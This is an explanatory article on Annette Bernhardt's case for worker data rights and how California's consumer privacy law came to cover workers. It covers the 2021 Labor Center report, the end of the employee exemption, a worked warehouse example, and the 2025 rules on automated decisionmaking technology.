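# Annette Bernhardt on worker data privacy and California's consumer privacy law

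## Bernhardt's case for worker data rights, 2021–2022

Worker data privacy concerns the information that employers gather about workers and job applicants, including where they are, how fast they work, what they type, and what software infers from the rest. American privacy law developed around consumers. California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), also began as a consumer law, but since the start of 2023 it has given workers at larger businesses rights over the data their employers hold about them. Annette Bernhardt, a sociologist at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, argues that workers need these rights but also need protections that a consumer law cannot provide, above all limits on what data employers may collect and how they may use it. She counts employees, job applicants and independent contractors as workers.

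Bernhardt came to the subject from research on low-wage jobs. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1993, five years as policy co-director of the National Employment Law Project, and many studies of minimum wages and of employers who break workplace laws. In 2021 she became director of the Labor Center's new Technology and Work Program. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) gives her current title as senior tech policy advisor at the center.

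Bernhardt set out her case in *Data and Algorithms at Work: The Case for Worker Technology Rights*, which she wrote with Lisa Kresge and Reem Suleiman, researchers in her programme. The Labor Center published the report in November 2021. Two months later, when the White House was collecting comments for a planned bill of rights for an automated society, the three sent it a short letter, *General Comments by the UC Berkeley Labor Center* (Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman, 2022), with the full report attached. Their starting point was that American employers could gather and use data on workers with almost no legal constraint. Workers mostly had no right to know what data their employers had collected or passed on, or to review or correct it.

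Much of the report concerns electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Electronic monitoring means collecting data on workers' activity, location or communications by technical means, often continuously. Teleperformance, a call-centre company, used webcams and image-recognition software to watch people working from home. If the software detected a breach of the rules, such as private use of a mobile phone, it could alert a manager at once. Algorithmic management means using software to make or assist decisions about workers, such as hiring, scheduling, pay, discipline and firing. A system called Percolata combines both practices. It measures customer traffic and staff activity in shops, estimates a sales productivity score for each worker, and uses those scores to draw up the work schedule.

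### The worker-data principles

Data rights are one of the nine principles that Bernhardt and colleagues offered legislators. The others cover the goals and scope of the law, disclosure, electronic monitoring, algorithms, discrimination, organising and bargaining, impact assessments, and enforcement.

The report's principle on worker data would first limit what employers collect to data that is "necessary and essential for workers to do their jobs". This is a strict form of data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The report defines worker data broadly, so the limit covers identity details, health and biometric information, productivity figures, social media activity and anything an algorithm has inferred. The wording is probably too strict if read literally, because an employer needs a worker's bank details to pay her, even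 though she does not need them to do her job. The report's separate rule on electronic monitoring is more flexible. It would allow monitoring that is strictly necessary for core business tasks, workers' safety or legal compliance, provided the employer uses the least invasive means.

Home care shows that states can satisfy the same law with more or less intrusive monitoring. A 2016 federal law requires states to verify that home care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, made their visits. California asks workers to enter the details in an online portal. Some other states make them install a phone app that tracks their location in real time, and states may add facial recognition or fingerprints. California's lighter version was partly due to union pressure. According to GovTech's *Employee Data Collection Sparks Labor Advocate Concern*, a reposted San Francisco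 Chronicle story about the 2021 report, the care workers' union SEIU Local 2015 had pushed back against location tracking.

A worker would exercise the next set of rights herself. She should be able to access, correct and download her data. The employer would have to tell her why and how it collected the data, whether it had inferred any of it, and whether it had used any of it in an employment decision, including a decision not to hire. It would also have to correct inaccurate data promptly. According to the report, HireRight, a background-check company, keeps a database in which retailers report employees for theft or fraud, including alleged thefts that never led to legal action. These rights could help a job applicant listed there, who cannot answer an entry until she knows it exists.

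The remaining two demands restrict sharing data outside the company, and neither makes an exception for workers who consent. Employers should not sell or license worker data to third parties "under any circumstances", because the prospect of income would tempt them to invade workers' privacy. They should also never share an individual's biometric or other health data unless the law requires it.

Evidence from 2026 supports the worry about data leaking out of the workplace, though in this case through monitoring software rather than sales by employers. Researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley found that some of the most common monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal data to data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it, as ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026) reports. Fortune's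 *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports 121 instances across nine platforms, with Meta among the recipients. A ban on sale that applied only to employers would not cover this sharing. Bernhardt and colleagues had allowed for this by extending employers' obligations to vendors of workplace technology, a clause that now looks at least as important as the ban on sale.

### Consent and consumer law

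Privacy rules often rely on notice and consent. A company discloses what it collects, and a person who objects can decline. Bernhardt and colleagues think this is a poor basis for rules about work. A customer who dislikes a shop's app can delete it and still buy groceries, but a warehouse worker who refuses to carry a scanner is in effect refusing the job. The researchers also think she cannot count on finding better terms elsewhere, because low-wage workers, women and workers of colour are in a labour market where employers often compete by cutting labour costs. Most of these workers have no union to negotiate for them.

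If that is right, protection has to bind the employer whatever the worker has signed. The limit on collection and the ban on sale both work this way. The rights to access and correction fit the argument less well, because somebody has to use them, and a worker too insecure to refuse monitoring may also be too insecure to ask for her file. The other principles partly address this problem. Unions and other worker organisations could use the rights on workers' behalf, and the law would forbid employers to retaliate. Workers would also have a private right of action, so they could sue over a violation without waiting for a regulator.

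*Data Laws at Work*, a Yale Law Journal essay about the European Union's data laws, takes the argument about consent further. It concludes that because workers, unlike consumers, are legally subordinate to the firms they work for, rights to transparency and consent are too weak to prevent the material harms of automated management. This challenges part of the 2021 report, which described the United States as well behind Europe and called for workers to have the right to see their data, a transparency right of the kind the essay considers too weak. The criticism does not apply to the report's proposed limits on data collection, which do not require workers to do anything.

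Bernhardt and colleagues argue that consumer law protects too little. It mainly covers privacy, which is only one of the eight kinds of harm they describe. Workers can also lose pay when timekeeping software deducts breaks they never managed to take. Hiring software can discriminate when a company trains it to look for people who resemble its current staff, who may be mostly white and male. Data use can also lead to injury. A warehouse could tell its staff that their scanners time every item, let them download the figures, fix any errors and sell none of the data, yet still use accurate figures to set a pace that hurts them.

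For this reason the authors want the new standards "first and foremost" in employment and labour law, enforced by the agencies that already police wages, safety and discrimination. In an email quoted by GovTech, Bernhardt compared technology rights to the safe workplaces, minimum wages and freedom to organise that workers won in the last century. California's AB 701, signed in 2021, is a small example of the approach. It limits speed quotas in warehouses so that they do not endanger safety, but it does not address how employers use technology to set the quotas.

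The emphasis was, if anything, stronger in the academic version of the report, *The Data-Driven Workplace and the Case for Worker Technology Rights* (Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman, 2023), published in ILR Review. Its summary of the harms includes bias and discrimination, deskilling, unsafe work speeds, and loss of autonomy and dignity, but not privacy. Nearly three years later, in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*, Khan and Bernhardt (2025) still complained that policymakers had rarely put workers at the centre of technology policy and had more typically worried about consumer privacy or existential risks from the most advanced AI models, though the two saw this beginning to change.

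The report calls consumer-focused laws "insufficient", which leaves room for them to be useful. It argues that workers should have the right to see and correct their files, and that right is much the same in a privacy statute as in a labour code. But a privacy statute is unlikely to limit how fast a person may be made to work.

### Evidence and objections

The report draws on interviews with technology and labour experts, including workers, as well as material from technology vendors and secondary research. Bernhardt and colleagues covered eleven sectors, from call centres to government offices, focusing on industries that often pay low wages. They described their examples as illustrations, not a full inventory, and did not measure how many employers use these systems or how often workers are harmed. Vendor material is a particularly weak guide to either, since it describes what a product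 can do, and a manager may never switch the feature on. In one of the report's examples, scheduling software can take account of workers' preferences and avoid giving anyone a late closing shift followed by an early opening one, but managers often leave those functions off.

Bernhardt and her co-authors regard discrimination, especially in hiring software, as the best-documented harm. They also cite high injury rates in Amazon's warehouses and research by Doellgast and O'Brady that found more stress among call-centre workers under intensive monitoring. For the use of software to predict who might join a union, they cite only a growing number of reports. They add that none of these harms is inevitable and that the same technologies can make work safer and less monotonous.

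Research that Hertel-Fernandez published in October 2024 set out to estimate how common automated management and surveillance are. California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* cites it as finding that a majority of American workers support laws regulating electronic monitoring. The 2021 report treats secrecy as the norm, which may overstate how common it is. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that many employers who use surveillance tools do so openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them, while others score and rank people without their knowledge, ABC News reports.

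The missing figures matter more for some demands than for others. A legislature can reasonably ban the sale of worker data without knowing how common the practice is, because the ban costs nothing to an employer who sells none. The report also calls for employers to assess the effects of each data-driven system before they adopt it and throughout its use. These assessments are expensive, so the frequency of harm should weigh more in deciding whether to require them.

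Employers objected to calling the tools surveillance. In a story carried by GovTech, Shoeb Mohammed, a policy advocate at the California Chamber of Commerce, described them as "commonplace workplace productivity tools" that give employees, customers and businesses transparent and unbiased access to workplace information. The dispute is partly about wording, since Bernhardt and colleagues concede that monitoring productivity is not harmful in itself and object to employers who use it to push people relentlessly. The main disagreement is about transparency. In the same story, a Teamsters official said that data from delivery vehicles could inform performance warnings to drivers, while a UPS spokesperson said that the company did not use its technology for discipline. The report proposes roughly what a driver would need to find out which account was true, which is access to the data and an explanation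 of how managers had used it.

Mohammed also argued that if the law copied consumer protections into the workplace, an employee who had used work email to harass a colleague could demand that the employer delete the messages, which might leave the victim without evidence for a later claim. An absolute right to delete would create that risk, but the report's worker-data principle includes only rights to access, correct and download data, none of which erases the record. His example lends some support to Bernhardt's view that rules written for consumers fit the workplace badly.

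A version of his worry is still justified. An employee under investigation might use a right of access to find out who had complained about him, or a right of correction to contest a true account, and the report has no exception for confidential complaints and no procedure for deciding which account is accurate. Legislators would have had to settle such details, and their deadline was 1 January 2023, when the employee exemption, the temporary clause that kept most workplace data outside the CCPA, was due to expire. Jesse Gabriel, who chaired the State Assembly's privacy committee, expected progress on the issue in the 2022 session.

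## The end of the employee exemption and what workers gained, 2018–2023

The Legislature passed the CCPA in a deal with Californians for Consumer Privacy, which agreed to withdraw a privacy initiative it had qualified for the ballot. The governor signed the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018), on 28 June 2018. It defined a consumer as any California resident and counted employment-related information as personal information. Read literally, it gave workers the same rights against their employers as customers had against businesses.

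The Legislature ruled out that reading before the Act took effect on 1 January 2020. According to Sircar, Basabe and colleagues, in *California Consumer Privacy Act's Employee and B2B Exemptions to Expire*, Governor Newsom signed AB 25 on 11 October 2019, and it kept most workplace data outside the Act until the start of 2021. The California Chamber of Commerce instead traces the exemption to the 2018 negotiations in its position paper, *California Privacy Rights Act*. But it also says that many companies later wanted more certain wording, which they would hardly have needed if the 2018 text had already exempted them.

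AB 1281, signed on 29 September 2020, would have extended the exemption by a year, but only if voters rejected Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), that November. They approved it, and the CPRA extended the exemption to 1 January 2023. The Chamber says that the negotiators had added an expiry date to bring everyone back to negotiate rules for employee data, but no such rules emerged. In 2022 Assembly Member Evan Low proposed making the exemption permanent (AB 2871) or extending it to 2026 (AB 2891), but neither bill passed. A third bill, AB 1102, would have extended it to 2025 but never came to a vote, as the law firm O'Melveny reports in *California Workers Gain New Data Privacy Rights in 2023* (2022). The Legislature adjourned on 31 August 2022, and the exemption expired by default. The rights may be poorly suited to the workplace because nobody had rewritten them for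 it.

Two parts of the CCPA had applied to workers throughout the exemption. Employers had to give notice at collection, which told workers what kinds of data they collected and why. Workers could also sue if a business's poor security exposed certain unencrypted data about them.

### The Chamber's objections

A year after the exemption expired, the Chamber was still asking the Legislature to restore it permanently. It argued that an employee who requested all her personal information could force her employer to search thousands of documents, including every email with her name in it. It also warned that an employee planning a lawsuit could use the request to get around the court rules on exchanging evidence. Someone accused of harassment could demand that the company delete his messages, the example Mohammed had given in 2021, and an employee with bad reviews could insist on "correcting"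 them, according to the Chamber. It added that the Labor Code already lets workers see their payroll records, their personnel records and any document they have signed.

The fears about deletion and correction look exaggerated. An employer may keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, and it may refuse to change a record that is probably accurate. The objection about cost is stronger. The rules excuse a business from searching its files only under narrow conditions. A worker who requests her data may well be preparing a lawsuit, and she does not have to say why she wants it. Privileged communications with the company's lawyers stay protected, but someone still has to find and remove them.

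The Chamber argues in its paper that if the state wants to regulate employee data, it should do so "through a separate statutory framework". Bernhardt agrees on this point and had been asking for such a framework since 2021, though hers would have restricted employers far more than the CCPA does.

### Bernhardt's response

On 9 January 2023 Bernhardt welcomed the change in a short article for the university's Berkeley Blog, *California Takes a First Step Towards Worker Data Rights* (2023). She wrote that workers could now find out that employers were monitoring them and why, see their data, ask to correct or delete it, and opt out of its sale. She expected workers and policymakers to get their first look inside the "black box" of workplace technology, which they needed before deciding what to do about it.

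Her example was a group of truck drivers in Seattle who found out that cameras in their cabs used facial recognition and tracked their eye movements. They went on strike for a day and won the right to cover the cameras. The case supports her view that information is useful, but the drivers also had to strike to change the company's practice. Knowing about the cameras would not have been enough for a driver whose colleagues were unwilling to walk out.

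Bernhardt argued that transparency alone was not enough. Much of the article restates the 2021 principles on monitoring, bargaining and enforcement, which she said the law still lacked. She argued that employers should not automate decisions about hiring, firing or discipline, because the systems are unreliable. She also wanted productivity monitoring regulated for health and safety, citing growing evidence of injuries in warehouses and call centres.

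She also went too far in claiming that this was the first time American workers would have the right to know when employers were monitoring them, and for what purpose. Since 1998, Connecticut has required employers to give employees written notice of the types of electronic monitoring they may use. A New York law in force since May 2022 requires private employers to tell new employees in writing if they monitor phone calls, email or internet use. Neither state requires employers to explain the purpose of the monitoring or hand over the data. California's notice at collection did cover purposes, but larger businesses had owed it to their workers since 2020. The rights to see, correct and delete the data were new. O'Melveny makes the safer claim that California was the first state to extend consumer data privacy rights to workers, at a time when Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia had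 permanently exempted them.

### Which employers the law covers

In June 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting evidence on automated surveillance at work. Bernhardt, Kresge and Feng (2023) wrote in *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Request* that the CCPA gave its rights to "all workers, including independent contractors". They probably meant every type of worker, since they had just praised two bills for covering contractors as well as employees. Taken literally, the statement is wrong; the January article correctly referred to workers at large businesses.

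The CCPA applies to for-profit businesses that operate in California and meet at least one of three tests. The first is annual gross revenue above $26.625 million, raised from $25 million in January 2025 (Cole and Ocampo, 2025, *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025*). Alston & Bird (2026) still gave the threshold as about $26.6 million in August 2026, and the next inflation adjustment is due in January 2027. A smaller business is covered if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The number of employees doesn't matter, so a firm with several hundred low-paid staff and $20 million in revenue would normally fall outside the law.

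Government bodies and many nonprofits are also exempt from the CCPA, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). The Agency, which writes and enforces the rules under the CCPA, therefore cannot use the law to regulate how a county hospital or a state school treats data on its staff. The exemption also covers Bernhardt's employer, a public university.

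### The rights and their limits

The statute, as reproduced in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, does not list separate rights for workers. Workers have the same rights as consumers, in wording that often refers to goods and services.

The right to know is the broadest. A worker can ask which categories of data her employer has collected, where the data came from, why the employer collected it and what kinds of third parties received it. She can also ask for the specific data, in a format she can take elsewhere. The response must cover the previous twelve months and, if she asks, anything collected since 1 January 2022, unless finding the older material would take disproportionate effort. She can make this request twice in twelve months. The employer must withhold some items, such as her Social Security number and her biometric data, but it must tell her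 that it holds them.

Under the right to correct, the employer decides, at least initially, whether to change a worker's record. It has to weigh the nature of the information, how it obtained it and any documents on either side, and it may refuse if the record is more likely than not accurate. If the information came from someone else and the employer has nothing to support it, the worker's statement that it is wrong may be enough. This would help a job applicant whom a retailer had wrongly reported for theft, but the right probably does not cover the HireRight database in the 2021 report. The CCPA excludes activities regulated by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which generally covers background checks.

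The right to deletion covers only data that the business collected from the worker, so O'Melveny advises employers that they need not delete data they generated themselves or obtained elsewhere. Employers may also keep data they need to perform a contract, protect security, comply with the law or support internal uses that the worker would reasonably expect. The exception for internal uses could cover much of ordinary personnel management.

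A worker can tell her employer to stop selling her data or sharing it for targeted advertising, and the employer must comply within fifteen business days. A sale includes any transfer of data in exchange for something of value, not only money. Passing data to a payroll or monitoring company is not a sale if that company works under a contract that meets the regulations. Such a company may not sell the data to brokers. The leaks from monitoring software revealed in 2026 would therefore probably breach these rules if they involved a covered employer's California staff.

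The right to limit the use of sensitive data covers information such as precise location, health, union membership and the contents of private messages. It has wide exceptions, and it applies only if the employer uses the data to infer characteristics about the worker. In one of the Agency's examples, an employer that scans outgoing email to stop leaks of sensitive information need not offer a right to limit, but scanning the same email for other purposes would not qualify for that exception. Another example permits fingerprint or face scans to control entry to secure areas, but not indefinite storage of the scans.

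Finally, an employer may not retaliate against an employee, applicant or contractor for using any of these rights. The statute names all three groups, and this is one of the few places where its drafters plainly had workers in mind. Under the CCPA, however, a worker can sue only over certain data breaches, not over retaliation or a refused request. Damages are $107 to $799 per incident or the actual loss, whichever is greater. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows the same restriction on lawsuits in the text as of January 2026. The Agency and the state attorney general enforce everything else. The maximum fine is $2,663 per violation, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024), and higher if the violation was intentional.

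### A warehouse worker's request

Suppose an order picker in a large company's warehouse asks for her scan-rate records, and the company receives her request on 1 June. It must confirm receipt and explain how it will check her identity. It has 45 calendar days to answer, until 16 July, including the time it spends checking her identity. If it needs longer, it must tell her why, and the final deadline becomes 30 August. Its scanner vendor must help retrieve the data.

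When the file arrives, she notices that the system marked her as idle for forty minutes one afternoon. Her scanner had broken. She requests a correction, which starts a new 45-day period that can be extended to 90 days, and encloses the message she sent her supervisor at the time. The company must consider the message. If it accepts her account, it must correct the record, make sure the error does not return and instruct its vendor to do the same. But it might reply that the log is accurate because she scanned nothing for those forty minutes. The mistake is in the word "idle", and the regulations leave the employer to decide first whether that word is a false fact or a manager's interpretation. If the company refuses the correction, it must give its reasons, and it can reject the same complaint for the next six months unless she produces new evidence.

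She then asks the company to delete all her scan data. The company can argue that it generated the rates itself, and that it needs the underlying scans to manage performance, a use she would expect. If the scans are part of her personnel file, the Labor Code may require the company to keep them for three years after she leaves. The company must explain any refusal, delete any data that no exception covers, and use the rest only for the purpose that justified keeping it. She might be unwise to insist on deletion, because the records could be her best evidence if the pace of work injures her.

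Throughout these months the scanner keeps timing her. The company may discipline her over the forty minutes while it considers the correction, and the correction rules do not require it to withdraw the warning if it later fixes the record. It may fire her for a low scan rate, as long as the request was not the reason. If she believes it was, she can complain to the Agency, but she cannot sue under the CCPA herself. Her protection against a dangerous quota comes from AB 701, the 2021 warehouse law, rather than from her privacy rights.

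### What Bernhardt had asked for

The table sets the main data demands in the 2021 report beside the CCPA.

| Bernhardt's demand in 2021 | What the CCPA gives workers |
|---|---|
| Employers collect only data "necessary and essential" to the job | Collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a disclosed purpose |
| Workers can see and download their data | Yes, on request, usually within 45 days |
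| Employers explain whether they used the data in an employment decision | General purposes only, apart from later rules on some automated decisions |
| Employers promptly correct errors | Yes, on request, if the employer finds an error |
| No sale of worker data in any circumstances | Sale allowed until the worker opts out |
| No sharing of biometric or health data unless the law requires it | A right to limit some uses and disclosures |
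| Workers can sue over violations | Only after certain data breaches |

On deletion the CCPA goes further than the report, which had not asked for it. The largest differences concern sale and collection.

A ban on selling workers' data protects even those who have never heard of it. An opt-out has more serious problems than the fifteen days. A worker has to learn that her employer sells data, find the form and be willing to send it to the people who set her shifts. By the time she objects, a buyer may already have her data and have no duty to return it.

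Bernhardt would limit collection to what the worker needs to do her job, while the statute limits it to what the employer needs for a purpose it has chosen. Under the regulations, that purpose must match what people would reasonably expect given their relationship with the business, the kind of data and the clarity of the notice. The employer must then consider the minimum data required, the possible harm and any safeguards. A picker can fetch items without being timed, so recording her scan rate fails Bernhardt's test, but it would probably pass the statutory one if the company had announced it clearly. Even if a purpose fails the statutory test, the company may still go ahead with the worker's consent, which Bernhardt considers close to meaningless in a low-wage job.

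The statutory test might still limit monitoring that does not work. In the White House comment, Bernhardt and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Ravid and others, covering 94 studies, which found that electronic performance monitoring raised workers' stress but found "little evidence" that it improved their performance. A practice that harms people and achieves nothing is hard to call proportionate. But the finding is an average across many kinds of work, and an employer with evidence that its own system raises output would have a reasonable answer.

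The same comment casts doubt on Bernhardt's hope that the law would show policymakers how employers use technology. Five months after the exemption ended, she and her colleagues still described a "dearth" of reliable data on which technologies employers use. They relied on surveys, including one of 10,000 retail and food service workers in which 80 per cent said their employers used technology to monitor the quality of their work. An access request gives a worker her own data but gives the state nothing, and a researcher would have to persuade many workers to make requests and share the results.

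### AB 1651, the fuller alternative

Bernhardt preferred the Workplace Technology Accountability Act, *Assembly Bill No. 1651* (2022), which Assembly Member Ash Kalra introduced in the California Legislature in January 2022. She and her colleagues ranked it and a Massachusetts version as the strongest proposals on worker technology in the country. The bill would have put the rules in the Labor Code and applied them to state and local government as well as business, but it did not become law.

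Under the bill, the company in the warehouse case could not have used the disputed forty minutes against the worker while it investigated. If it found an error, it would have had to review any decision based on the bad data. It could not have fired her based on monitoring data without independent evidence, such as a supervisor's own records. The state's occupational safety division would have reviewed the productivity system before the company used it. Employers could not have sold worker data, even in aggregated form, and workers could have sued. The state labour agency would have received copies of the monitoring notices, giving policymakers a broader view of monitoring than individual requests provide.

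Even so, AB 1651 would not have stopped the company from timing her. It would have allowed employers to collect data "strictly necessary" for any of several purposes, including assessing performance. This test was looser than the 2021 one and probably more workable. The bill would have limited monitoring by requiring employers to use the least invasive means, monitor the fewest workers and collect the least data that would serve the purpose. Bernhardt and colleagues also noted that the bill did not offer the right to organise and bargain over technology.

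The Chamber's complaint about cost would have been stronger against this bill than against the CCPA. The bill required a notice with fourteen elements for each form of monitoring, including an explanation of why no less invasive method would work. A large warehouse operator could absorb the cost, but the bill set no minimum size for employers, so a café with one security camera would have had to write the same notice.

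## The dispute over rules for automated decisions, 2024–2025

After AB 1651 failed, Bernhardt's most promising route was through the Agency. The CPRA had required it to write rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) that would give people access to information and a right to opt out. *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) reprints that requirement. The CCPA's existing rights apply to stored data. A warehouse worker can use them to obtain her scan rates, but not to find out whether software used those rates to select her for suspension, or to insist that a person decide instead. Bernhardt and colleagues had asked for that kind of explanation in 2021, and the Agency could require it through its rules without a new statute.

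Bernhardt's institution, the UC Berkeley Labor Center, was part of a coalition of unions, privacy groups and researchers and signed its three main letters to the Agency. Her name is not on the letters, and their wording is the coalition's, but the first two cite the 2021 report.

### What the coalition asked for

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) was one of 34 organisations that signed the first letter, on 26 February 2024. The signatories set out principles and did not propose changes to the wording of the Agency's draft. They wanted the rules to cover every important employment decision, and to cover software that assists a manager as well as software that replaces one. They argued that a score that makes a manager more likely to fire someone can do as much harm as a system that fires people by itself. They also warned that fine distinctions between degrees of reliance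 on software would let employers escape the rules.

The coalition wanted employers to tell workers which automated systems they used and, after a decision, what data the system used, what it produced and how the employer used the output. The coalition gave the example of customer ratings, which can reflect prejudice about a worker's race or accent. A worker who does not know that ratings affect her evaluation has no reason to challenge them.

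The coalition also wanted to give workers some control by having employers involve them in risk assessments, allowing unions to act for them, and letting them opt out of harmful or intrusive systems. The letter describes hotel software that sent housekeepers to rooms in an order that ignored where their heavy carts were. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University then worked with hotel workers and their union on a better design.

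The opt-out was the weakest of these requests. A system that assigns tasks to 300 pickers cannot easily leave one of them out, though the coalition claimed that an opt-out would be no harder to run at work than in housing or health care. An opt-out also fits badly with Bernhardt's argument that few low-wage workers are free to refuse.

The Agency began the formal process with its *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* of November 2024. The coalition responded with line edits in its second letter, which forty-five organisations, including the screenwriters' union WGA (2025), signed on 9 January 2025. The coalition proposed replacing the definition of ADMT with one from the state's own administrative manual, which covers a score or recommendation that "assist[s] or replace[s]" human judgment.

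The November text required employers to notify a worker individually after certain adverse decisions, such as a pay cut or dismissal. The coalition wanted to add changes to hours or shifts and discipline, including probation and involuntary transfer. It also wanted employers to give workers aggregate outputs, such as the five most common results and the share of people who received each. A picker's score of 41 tells her little unless she knows what other pickers scored. The coalition also wanted the text to say explicitly that a representative, such as a union or other worker organisation, could request information for a worker with her signed permission.

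The coalition asked the Agency to delete the opt-out exceptions for hiring, pay and work allocation. It also wanted to protect managers who overturned a system's decision on appeal, and to cut the time for answering the most serious appeals from 45 days or more to 14. Under another of its proposed edits, an employer that offered appeals instead of an opt-out would have had to evaluate the worker independently before relying on software to hire, fire, discipline or set pay. This requirement was closer to Bernhardt's own approach than the opt-out was, because it would have bound the employer whether or not the worker objected.

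In April the coalition urged the Agency to finish its work "without interference and undue influence", in an open letter carried by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025). Governor Newsom was among those who gave the Agency feedback, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025). On 9 May the Agency published a much narrower text.

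Bernhardt then submitted a short comment in her own name for 70 labour and civil society groups. According to a summary of the comment, she told the Agency that it had adopted none of the coalition's recommendations, and she called the revised rules "a profound lost opportunity, especially for workers". The coalition made the same case in a longer letter of 2 June, which EPIC (2025) and 40 other organisations signed.

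The complaint is accurate for the main edits. The Agency tightened the requirements for the person who hears an appeal, moving in the direction the coalition wanted, but it did not add the independence, protection from retaliation or shorter deadline that the coalition had sought. It had changed the definition of ADMT against the coalition's wishes.

### Three definitions of ADMT

The definition of automated decisionmaking technology matters most because the rights to notice, explanation and opt-out all depend on it. The Agency's December 2023 proposal covered any system that made a decision or that would "facilitate human decisionmaking". By November 2024 the system had to "substantially facilitate" it, which the Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (October 2024) explained as using the output as "a key factor" in a person's decision. The final definition covers only technology used to "replace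 human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted in the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*.

Under the regulation, technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

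Suppose software gives a picker a productivity score of 41 out of 100 and recommends a three-day suspension. Her supervisor understands what the score measures. He reads it alongside her attendance record and her message about a broken scanner, and he has the power to drop the matter. He suspends her anyway, mainly because of the score.

| Version | What counts as ADMT | The supervisor's use of the score |
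|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Technology that makes or executes a decision, or facilitates a human one | Covered |
| November 2024 | Technology that executes a decision, or replaces or substantially facilitates a human one | Covered, because the score was a key factor |
| Final rules, 2025 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Not covered, because he meets all three conditions |

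Under the final rules, the picker has no right to an explanation of how the score was used in her suspension. She could still request the score itself under the older right to know, if she had reason to think it existed.

If the supervisor had instead approved forty suspensions in ten minutes without opening a file, he would have failed the second condition and the ADMT rules would apply. The coalition was therefore wrong to write in June that "even a modicum of human involvement" would take a system outside the rules. The harder problem is a reviewer who passes the test and still defers to the software, since the test does not require a reviewer ever to disagree. In its January letter, the coalition had cited research showing that people tend to accept an automated result even when other evidence points against it.

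A significant decision at work means hiring, the allocation of work, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension or termination. A written warning would therefore fall outside the rules even if no person had looked at it. The Agency made the work allocation category cover only employees, so a ride-hailing driver who is an independent contractor has no ADMT rights over the algorithm that chooses which trips to offer her, though she probably has them over one that sets her pay for each trip.

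### The final rules

The Agency's board adopted the regulations unanimously on 24 July 2025. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Agency's rulemaking page, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Employers have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements.

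The Agency lists the rulemaking as complete, but it has kept open the possibility of widening the definitions later. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, told his colleagues that "nothing is written in stone". He was talking about rules that might prove unworkable, so he could equally have meant further cuts.

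An employer that uses ADMT for a significant decision must give workers a pre-use notice. According to the Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the notice must state the employer's specific purpose, which kinds of personal data affect the output, how the employer uses the output and how it will make the decision if a worker opts out. The employer may include this information in the notice at collection that the CCPA already required, and it may leave out trade secrets and some security information.

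After a decision, a worker can ask for an explanation. The employer must tell her enough about the system's logic to understand how it processed her data, and must explain what it decided and how it used the system's output to decide. As the coalition said, the rules no longer require the employer to give her the specific output, though it may. If the employer has used the system on her more than four times in a year, it may send an aggregate summary instead of explaining each decision.

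However, the Agency deleted the requirement to notify workers individually after an adverse decision, reasoning that they would already have received the pre-use notice. That notice is a poor substitute for a worker who received it with her hiring papers three years earlier. As the coalition pointed out in its June letter, a fast-food worker may never learn that an algorithm fired her, so she would have no reason to request the explanation.

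The opt-out has three exceptions that matter at work:

- In hiring, an employer need not offer it if it uses the ADMT solely for that purpose and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.
- The same conditions apply to decisions on pay and work allocation.
- For any significant decision, an employer can offer an appeal to a person instead.

Earlier drafts would have required employers to show that the technology was necessary and evaluate it for accuracy and bias before using the exceptions to the opt-out for hiring, pay and work allocation. The final rules still require the system to work and not to discriminate, but employers no longer have to do that evaluation first. In practice, the opt-out now applies only to promotion, demotion, suspension and termination, and only if the employer chooses to offer it instead of an appeal.

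The person who hears an appeal must understand the output, consider the evidence the worker sends and have the authority to change the decision. This could be the most useful part of the rules for a dismissed worker, if her employer offers an appeal. But she could go without wages for a long time, because the employer has 45 days to answer and can extend that to 90.

The risk assessment requirement applies more broadly than the others. An employer must conduct an assessment before it uses ADMT for a significant decision. It must also conduct one for certain automated processing based on systematic observation of job applicants, employees or contractors, whether or not the processing counts as ADMT. A warehouse that uses continuous scanner data to judge its pickers' performance would probably need an assessment even if a supervisor carefully reviewed every suspension.

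In the assessment, an employer weighs the risks to workers' privacy against the benefits of the processing. Under the CCPA, the assessment's goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits. An earlier draft of the rules would have banned processing in that case, but the final rules only restate the goal. They don't expressly require an employer to stop if it finds that the risks are greater. The employer also doesn't have to consult the workers it observes or show them the result, although the coalition had asked for both.

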